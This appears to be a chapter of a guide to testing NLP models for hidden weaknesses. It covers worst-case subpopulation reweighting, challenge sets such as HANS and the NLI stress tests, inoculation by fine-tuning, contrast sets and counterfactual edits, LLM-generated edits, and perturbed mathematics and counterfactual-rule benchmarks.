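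*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a second neural network to learn the adversarial distribution. This network gives more probability to examples on which the first model does badly, with a limit on how far the distribution can move from the original data. The tester doesn't need a list of attributes with this method, but the network may fail to find the worst distribution within the limit. The distribution it finds can also be harder to describe than a group such as "neutral pairs with a negation word".

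### What reweighting misses, and what it finds by mistake

All these calculations reweight existing examples, so they can't account for kinds of examples that nobody collected. If a set of reviews contains no sarcasm, neither does any subpopulation of it, and a model that always misreads sarcasm can pass at any α. The guarantee for "all subpopulations above 5%" applies only to the source the test set was drawn from, so it does not cover 5% of a company's future users if they write differently.

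Søgaard and colleagues take their results as evidence that reweighting old data cannot predict errors on new data, which is a little too strong. They tried only a few splits per task. Some other weighting might have matched the error on the new samples, since putting all the weight on a model's mistakes raises its error to 100% on any test set. But nobody could have known the right weighting before seeing the new data.

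Mislabelled examples cause the opposite problem. Suppose annotators gave 20 of 1,000 test examples the wrong gold label, and a model answers all 20 correctly but makes 30 real mistakes elsewhere. The test counts 50 errors. If the worst-case subset can be any set of examples, the worst 5% of the data is those 50, and 40% of them are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the full test. This share is larger for better models. If the model made only 5 real mistakes, 20 of the 25 counted errors would come from wrong labels.

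Defining subpopulations by broad attributes, such as topic or length, reduces the problem of wrong labels, because labeling errors spread evenly across the groups raise the measured error in each by a similar amount. It does not help when annotators struggle with one kind of text. For example, both annotators and the model may make more mistakes on sarcastic reviews. A tester who finds a subpopulation with high error should have new annotators relabel a sample of it without seeing the old labels or the model's answers, and then recompute the error.

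## Writing a challenge set for a suspected weakness

A challenge set is a test set written to probe one suspected weakness or linguistic phenomenon. By writing new sentences, a tester can see how a model handles sentences that nobody collected, which reweighting an existing test set can't show.

Researchers were already writing challenge sets in the 1980s and 1990s, when they tested parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence) on what they called test suites. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) explains that these consisted of artificial sentences, with a systematic design that kept different difficulties from interacting. One project wrote more than 4,000 items each for English, French and German, according to ISLRN's catalogue entry *TSNLP (Test Suites for NLP Testing)* (2014). Some items were deliberately ungrammatical, and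 testers reported the results on those separately, which would expose a parser that accepted everything. A 1996 suite for inference is still available as Stanford NLP's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, which has 346 problems.

Test suites then went out of fashion for about two decades. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) speculates that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them. Interest returned with neural models. An ordinary test contains each construction about as often as real text does, so a failure on a rare one hardly changes the score. The newer sets usually concentrate on a few phenomena instead of trying to cover them exhaustively, as the old suites did.

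### Building a set: HANS

A challenge set starts with a hypothesis about a shortcut, stated precisely enough to predict the model's answers. "The model is bad at grammar" is too vague. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposes three specific shortcuts for NLI, which it calls heuristics, and introduces a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for them.

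| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | Training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
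| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. They come from MultiNLI's training data, where the heuristics are usually right, so a model might learn them. The model may not learn much even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right with a second shortcut about negation.

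The next step is to write templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. One HANS template has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and uses the last three words of the premise as the hypothesis. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", for which the heuristic wrongly predicts entailment.

A model that never answered "entailment" would get full marks on a set made only of pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the wrong answer and five where it gives the right one. HANS has 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences.

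They also ruled out other explanations for a failure. Every noun they used makes sense with every verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as "The book read the student" would be. Where a template depends on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each relevant construction.

Finally, people have to check the labels. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers discarded 105 of 200 for missing an easy control question. Workers from the same population averaged 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its sentences resemble ones that psychologists use to study misreading. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.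 But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. All four got at least 93% of the entailed pairs right for every heuristic. The results on non-entailed pairs, where guessing would get 50%, were very different:

| Model | MultiNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
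|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS, but its overall accuracy of about 55% could be mistaken for slightly better than guessing. Testers should therefore report each subtype separately, since results also differ between subtypes of the same heuristic. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT got such pairs right about half the time when the proposed conclusion repeated the "if" clause, and never when it repeated the main clause.

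### A second case: the NLI stress tests

The hypotheses behind HANS came largely from counts of the training data. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues started instead from a model's mistakes. They read 100 pairs that a leading MultiNLI model had got wrong and sorted them by probable cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%. They then generated a large test for each of six causes. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) lists later tests of the same kind for definitions and other phenomena.

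Three of the six tests add a statement that is always true to an existing pair, which leaves the gold label unchanged. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, the word-overlap test adds "and true is true", and the length test adds that second phrase five times to the premise. The other three tests swap a word for its antonym, change quantities, or introduce a spelling mistake. The model that scored highest on the ordinary pairs, with 74.2%, got 39.5% on the negation test and 15.1% on the antonym test. Guessing among the three labels gets 33%.

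In the negation test, the models answered "neutral" too often, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike. The familiar shortcut of treating "not" as a sign of contradiction should have led to more pairs wrongly labelled "contradiction", but Naik and colleagues found no such increase when they counted the types of error. A challenge set is named after the weakness its author suspected, so a tester has to look at the wrong answers to see whether the suspicion was right.

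Unlike HANS, the antonym test does not balance its labels. Every gold label is "contradiction", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. A model that judged every example correctly might score lower, since at least two of three annotators agreed with that label on only 86% of sampled examples.

### Is the training data at fault, or the model?

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data never showed it what to do, or because it cannot learn to do it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest a way to tell. The tester fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on a small number of challenge examples. The tester then measures it again on new challenge examples and on the original test set. They tried this with two NLI models on five of the stress tests:

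| Stress test | Gap between original and challenge scores | Score on original test | Likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | Nearly closes | Stays high | The training data had no such examples |
| Spelling errors, length | Remains | Stays high | The model cannot adapt |
| Numerical reasoning | Closes | Falls | The two datasets follow different patterns |

Training ESIM on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, closed over 90% of the gap on the first two tests. The same number of examples also closed the gap on numerical reasoning, but a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of that test correctly, so a model could do well on it by learning a shortcut instead.

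They saw the same pattern in question answering on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that the original analysis did little to explain why this happens in question answering, and proposes changes to the method for that task. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for models that draw inferences from tables. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on the altered tests but lowered them on the original ones.

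Even when retraining closes the gap without lowering the model's score on the original test, the model may have learned only the template. Naik and colleagues retrained a model on MultiNLI plus a copy of every example with "and false is not true" added. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but fell to 49.0% when they replaced the phrase in the test with "green is not red". A better diagnosis would be to train the model on some templates and test it on others.

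When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from all the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. They then left some templates out of the added data. BERT's accuracy on sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors", still rose from 8% to 84% when the added data had no sentences of that type. But when they left out the passive sentences that entail the hypothesis and kept the ones that don't, BERT's accuracy on the omitted type fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

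A failure that follows from a model's design is the clearest sign of a limit. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". After training on all the HANS templates, it still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. A failure to improve after a few hundred examples is weaker evidence, since the model might learn from more.

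### The same model trained 100 times

A failure may also be specific to one training run. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The table compares these runs with the single run in the original HANS paper.

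| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
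| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

BERT failed consistently on passives across all 100 runs, but its 0% on the first row was specific to one run. A single run could not have shown this difference. Even several runs may be too few to estimate an average precisely. The scores in the first row have a standard deviation of 17 points, so the mean of five runs would have a standard error of nearly 8 points.

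The runs seem to reach distinct solutions rather than vary around a typical one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training loss, separated by settings with higher loss. Small random differences may therefore determine which of two strategies a model learns. Tests of a training method should cover many runs, and a deployed model should itself be tested, then tested again after retraining.

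### Old failures and current models

All of these NLI results come from models released in 2019 or earlier. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects that researchers often present the failures of outdated models as failures of the whole field. His main example is Adversarial SQuAD. On one version, the best model in the original 2017 study scored 39 F1, but BERT reached 64 and XLNet (2019) reached 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

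Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed trained language models. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. This matters because successive models can differ greatly. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a similar design, got 96%.

He asks anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. The last point applies most strongly to sets such as Adversarial NLI, whose writers looked for examples that a particular model got wrong. Someone reporting the HANS result fairly would say that BERT, a 2018 model, failed after training on MultiNLI when tested on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts that MultiNLI encourages.

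Bowman's objection is a reason to repeat old tests on new models, and he calls for tools that make this easier. He notes that developers try to reproduce earlier successes in new models but not earlier failures, so old failures predict a new model's behavior less reliably than old successes do. Still, the recent models that Yoon and colleagues tested have trouble with negation, as older models did, whereas some of the older tests that Gupta and colleagues examined are no longer difficult. A tester therefore can't tell from a result's age whether a new model will have the same weakness.

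Retesting a newer model with HANS requires new sentences and another look at the hypothesis. HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences may be in the model's training data. A tester can easily make new ones by filling the templates with different words, much as others generate new variants of mathematics problems. McCoy and colleagues predicted the three heuristics from counts in MultiNLI, but a general-purpose model that answers from a prompt may never have trained on MultiNLI as a task. If it hasn't, those counts give no reason to expect it to confuse subjects with objects, though it still may.

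### What the error rate depends on

The author's choice of templates largely determines the score. In the original BERT run, the model would have scored 39% on overlap pairs made only from the fourth row of the table above, and 0% on pairs made only from the first. HANS gives each of the five types equal weight, for an average of 16%, but nothing about language requires that weighting. Generating 1,000 pairs from a template measures accuracy precisely for that template and its vocabulary, but not for constructions the author left out.

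A model's score on a challenge set doesn't predict how often the model will fail in use. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradict the overlap heuristic, so a model that got every such pair wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on similar data.

A challenge set can be very strong evidence about the worst case, though. If the admissible set includes plain sentences about doctors and lawyers, BERT's 0% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects means that its worst-case error is 100%, which no adversary could raise. But an adversary could find other failures, and a challenge set covers only the ones its author thought of. In the error analysis by Naik and colleagues, 26% of the mistakes had no obvious cause, 12% were on examples that required knowledge of the world, and 6% were on examples that were ambiguous even to people. The stress tests cover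 none of these, so they leave out 44% of the errors analyzed.

Fixing a model's failures on a challenge set may not fix the underlying weakness. McCoy and colleagues took the BERT model that scored 100% on HANS after extra training and tested it on another set of overlap pairs, which swap the two sides of a comparison. The extra training had raised its accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

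## Editing examples so that the right answer changes

A template can produce thousands of test sentences, but they will all look like "The doctor paid the actor". To test a model on more natural text, a tester can take a real example and edit it just enough to change the right answer. The topic and most of the wording stay the same, so a model that relies only on those features will give both versions the same answer and get at least one of them wrong.

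Researchers use these edits both to train models and to test them, and the edits have worked better for testing. Counterfactually augmented data pairs training examples with minimally edited copies whose gold label differs, to keep a model from learning shortcuts. A contrast set is a test example together with small edits of it, most of which change the gold label, and is used to expose shortcuts that a model has already learned.

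### What an edit looks like

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited a film review whose writer had high hopes for the film despite a bad notice in the newspaper. Changing two words was enough:

| Original (negative) | Edited (positive) |
|---|---|
| I was extremely tolerant, and sat through the entire film. | I was extremely amused, and sat through the entire film. |
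| I felt quite sick by the end. | I felt quite happy by the end. |

In natural language inference (NLI), an editor can change either the premise or the hypothesis. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) give an example in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". Changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" makes the pair a contradiction.

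Another of their examples keeps the hypothesis, "A woman uses a tool", and changes the premise. In the original premise the woman is cutting something with scissors, so the hypothesis follows. In the edited premise she is "reading something about scissors", and the new label is contradiction. That label is debatable, since a woman who is reading could also be using a tool, so the edited pair may be neutral. Changing what a sentence means is easier than producing the intended label.

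### Edits as training data

Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to edit 2,500 IMDb film reviews and 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. The workers had to edit each text so that a given new label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected the edited reviews themselves and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, they had three other workers check each new label, and discarded about 9% of the data. An edit took four or five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

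They then trained sentiment classifiers on different mixtures of original and edited reviews. The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a simple classifier that weighs individual words, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original reviews | Simple classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
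| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original + 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The simple classifier trained on original reviews had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Workers left such words unchanged because a horror film can be good, so each word appeared in both the positive and negative versions of the same review. In the combined data, these words therefore did not help predict whether a review was positive.

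Kaushik and colleagues also tested five kinds of model on text from other sources (Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews). Models trained on the mixed data were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and by about four points each on tweets and Yelp reviews.

They tested NLI only on SNLI pairs and edited versions of them, so the results don't show whether the edits help with NLI text from another source. Training BERT on a mixture of 8,300 original and edited pairs, instead of 8,300 original pairs, raised its accuracy on edited pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% and lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The mixture also weakened the shortcut that Gururangan and colleagues had found. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on original pairs after training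 on the original data, but 44.0% after training on the mixture.

### Why the benefit is disputed

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the mixture of 8,300 pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on just the 1,700 pairs the workers had started from. On MultiNLI, the mixture did better than the 1,700 starting pairs but no better than the 8,300 ordinary ones, so the edits had helped only as any extra data would.

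The model trained on the mixture did worse on Naik and colleagues' negation test than models trained on either of the other sets, so adding the edits had made the model less robust on this test.

An edited pair repeats most of the original's wording, so it adds less variety than a new pair. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the mixture of original and edited pairs, and 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. They argue that if crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

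Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. A worker turns the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on this pair can learn that the verb matters. But because the number of children is the same in both versions, the model can also learn to ignore the number, and then it will fail when another editor changes "two" to "three".

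A little arithmetic shows why the model can't tell the two cases apart. Suppose that some feature has an average value of +*m* in examples with one label and −*m* in examples with the other. The editor never touches this feature, so each edited copy keeps the old value and gets the opposite label. With one copy per original, half the examples with the first label are now originals and half are edited copies, so the feature's average among them is

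$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-m) = 0$$

The same holds for the other label, so the feature no longer predicts anything. This is desirable for "horror" in a film review, but it also happens to every meaningful feature that the editors leave unchanged. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, adding the edited examples increases the error if the edited features carry too little of the useful information.

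They found the same effect in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are the accuracies on different types of edit, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
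| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised scores on insertions by about four points and lowered them on negation by about 14. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because that category is broader and overlaps with the others. In a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words beat training on ordinary data on every type of edit tested, so the harm isn't inevitable.

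When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the amount of data constant, accuracy on MultiNLI rose, as expected if narrow edits are the problem. However, collecting more edits in the same way added little variety, and the edited data was better than ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. Compared with ordinary data, edited data also made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's (70.0% against 73.8%), perhaps because RoBERTa had already learned more from its longer general training.

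The workers' edits also reinforced an old shortcut, using negation words to predict contradiction. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation word, and the edits increased its share. Joshi and He collected MultiNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. RoBERTa got 63.3% of them right after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the edited data. This drop is better evidence of a negation shortcut than a low score on the negation test, which models can fail for other reasons.

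None of this overturns the original results for sentiment, which came from a different task and mostly from weaker models. Reviews are also longer than NLI hypotheses, so an editor usually has to change several things. Results from looser edits fit this explanation. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on the rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

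### Contrast sets

Nobody can fill every gap in a test set, so Gardner and colleagues propose filling the space around individual test examples. They define a contrast set *C(x)* as a sample of inputs within some small distance of a test example *x*, each with its own gold label. There is no good formula for the distance between sentences, so an expert decides what counts as a small change.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know which abilities it was supposed to test. The writers list those abilities, pick examples from the test set and edit them accordingly. They should not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would bias the set towards that model's quirks.

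The researchers did this for ten datasets. An edit usually took one to three minutes, but up to fifteen for parsing, where the editor also had to redo the grammatical analysis. They tested a strong model of the time on each dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Edits / sets | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 994 / 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
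| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 488 / 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 401 / 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 150 / 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 / 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic | 947 / 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about who is who | 700 / 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
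| ROPES | Applying a cause to a new situation | 974 / 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 339 / 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 / 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points on the contrast sets. The datasets use different measures, so the drops aren't comparable across them. The models date from 2020 or earlier, and Gupta and colleagues have since tested newer models on contrast sets.

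The edited examples might be harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering both the original examples and edited ones written by other members of the team. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, much less than the models' scores. On Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may account for a good part of the model's drop.

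Sorting the edits by type helps explain the errors. Many DROP questions ask which of two events happened first, and paragraphs in the original data usually describe events in the order they happened. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning but only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, which is consistent with it relying on paragraph order.

### How to read a consistency score

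Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every member correctly, including the original example. For *n* sets,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{(x',y')\in C(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y']$$

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single mistake makes the whole product 0.

Consistency is therefore lower than accuracy even for a model that uses no shortcut. If a model gets 90% of examples right and its mistakes are independent of one another, it gets a whole set of four right with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. For 100 sets of four, 90% accuracy means 40 mistakes, and consistency depends on where they fall:

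| Where the 40 mistakes fall | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All in the same ten sets | 90% |
| At random | 65.6% |
| One in each of 40 sets | 60% |

A shortcut tends to produce the pattern in the last row, because a model that gives the same answer before and after the edit gets some members of a set right and the others wrong. But at this accuracy, the last row is only 5.6 points below chance, so a consistency of about 60% would be weak evidence of a shortcut. The baseline also depends on the size of the set.

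For datasets with one edit per original, the consistency expected from independent mistakes is the product of the two accuracies. On IMDb, BERT scores 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, which gives an expected consistency of 79.0%. The observed figure is 77.8%, so the consistency score adds almost nothing to the two separate accuracies.

The parsing test, by contrast, uses sentences with an ambiguous preposition. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that ignored the words after "with" would get exactly one sentence in each pair right, so its consistency would be zero. If mistakes on the two sentences were independent, consistency would be 29.8%. The measured consistency was well below that, at 17.3%, which supports Gardner and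 colleagues' conclusion that the parser mostly fails to change its answer when the phrase changes.

BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. Its sets average nearly five edits each, so independent mistakes would give a consistency of roughly 17% if all the sets were the same size, and somewhat more if their sizes vary. The observed consistency is 59.0%, which suggests that the model fails repeatedly on some passages and handles the rest well. Anyone who reports consistency should therefore also report the size of the sets and separate accuracies for originals and edits.

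### Edits written by language models

Writing and checking the IMDb contrast sets took three people about 70 hours. A language model can do the editing much faster. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 3,000 edited SNLI hypotheses in 90 minutes. Each prompt contained the premise, the hypothesis and the target label, with an instruction to change as little as possible. ELECTRA-small, a small language model trained on SNLI, scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on the edited examples.

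It is hard to know how much of that drop is real, because Lin read a random tenth of the edits and judged them accurate but does not report how many were wrong. If the model understood edited pairs as well as ordinary ones, but was marked wrong whenever the intended label was wrong, a label error rate of about 6.5% would explain the whole drop. A sample of 300 edits would be enough to test this explanation, since it would contain about 20 errors at that rate. If a careful reader found none, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

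Lin also added the 3,000 edits to the training data. Accuracy on those edits rose to 90.6%, which is weak evidence of improvement because the model had trained on them. On a new set of edits by Gemini, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%.

In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) first ask a language model which words in a text led to its label, then ask it to change as few of those words as possible. Terms vary between such papers. Here, a counterfactual explanation is an edit that changes a classifier's answer, whether or not the right answer also changes. Their "contrast sets" consist of rewrites that keep the original label, the opposite of what Gardner and colleagues mean by the term.

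Asking a model to check the labels on its own edits is unreliable, as Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) show in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In one task, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. How often the model's answer matched the intended one varied widely across models, and accuracy on the original questions didn't explain the differences.

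A model can make the same mistake twice, so high agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct either. On a set of medical cases, the models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of the errors that doctors had confirmed.

Checking with a different model avoids some of this, but two models may share a shortcut. If both treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, they will give the same wrong label to the examples that the test needs. The model under test should never do the filtering, because dropping every edit where its prediction differs from the label would remove its failures from the test. The safest check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the intended labels, and to report how often theirs differ.

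### Changing the numbers in a problem

In arithmetic, a program can work out the new right answer, so nobody has to label the edited questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template has rules that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a total to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 test sets of 100 questions.

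The researchers checked that each template reproduced the original answer when they put the original numbers back in, and they read ten samples from every template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the test would measure reasoning more than the ability to multiply large numbers.

Of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 did better on the original GSM8K questions than on the typical set of new variants. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, then OpenAI's strongest general model. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions may have leaked into the training data. That is plausible, but the 25 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions.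 If those happen to have slightly easier numbers than the average variant, most models will do better on them without having memorised anything.

The paper also emphasises how much each model's score varied among the 50 sets. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone can produce gaps this large, because each set has only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The variation shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another that needs the same steps, but it doesn't show any fragility beyond what the model's average error rate implies.

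Other variants add conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and fell faster as conditions accumulated. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match patterns rather than reason formally. But the added conditions also make the problems harder, and the researchers note that each one does not necessarily add exactly one step.

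Accuracy dropped most when the edit added a remark that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and also fell significantly for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer models, which sometimes failed on questions the models had altered themselves, but flaws in the alterations may have caused these failures.

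### Changing the rules

A tester can also keep the numbers and change the rules, as Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* For instance, 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks use a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, or a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped. For logic, the researchers rewrote premises to contradict common sense and asked whether a conclusion followed from them.

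A model might fail such a task because it didn't interpret the new rule correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. A model that passes this check but gets the sum wrong has interpreted the rule correctly but failed to apply it to the sum.

GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 did better than chance under most of the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only in familiar conditions. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, so a gap doesn't prove that a model can't reason, but it does make a high score on ordinary sums poor evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar ones. Few users will ask for a sum in base 9, and whether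 the gap matters depends on whether the admissible set includes such sums.

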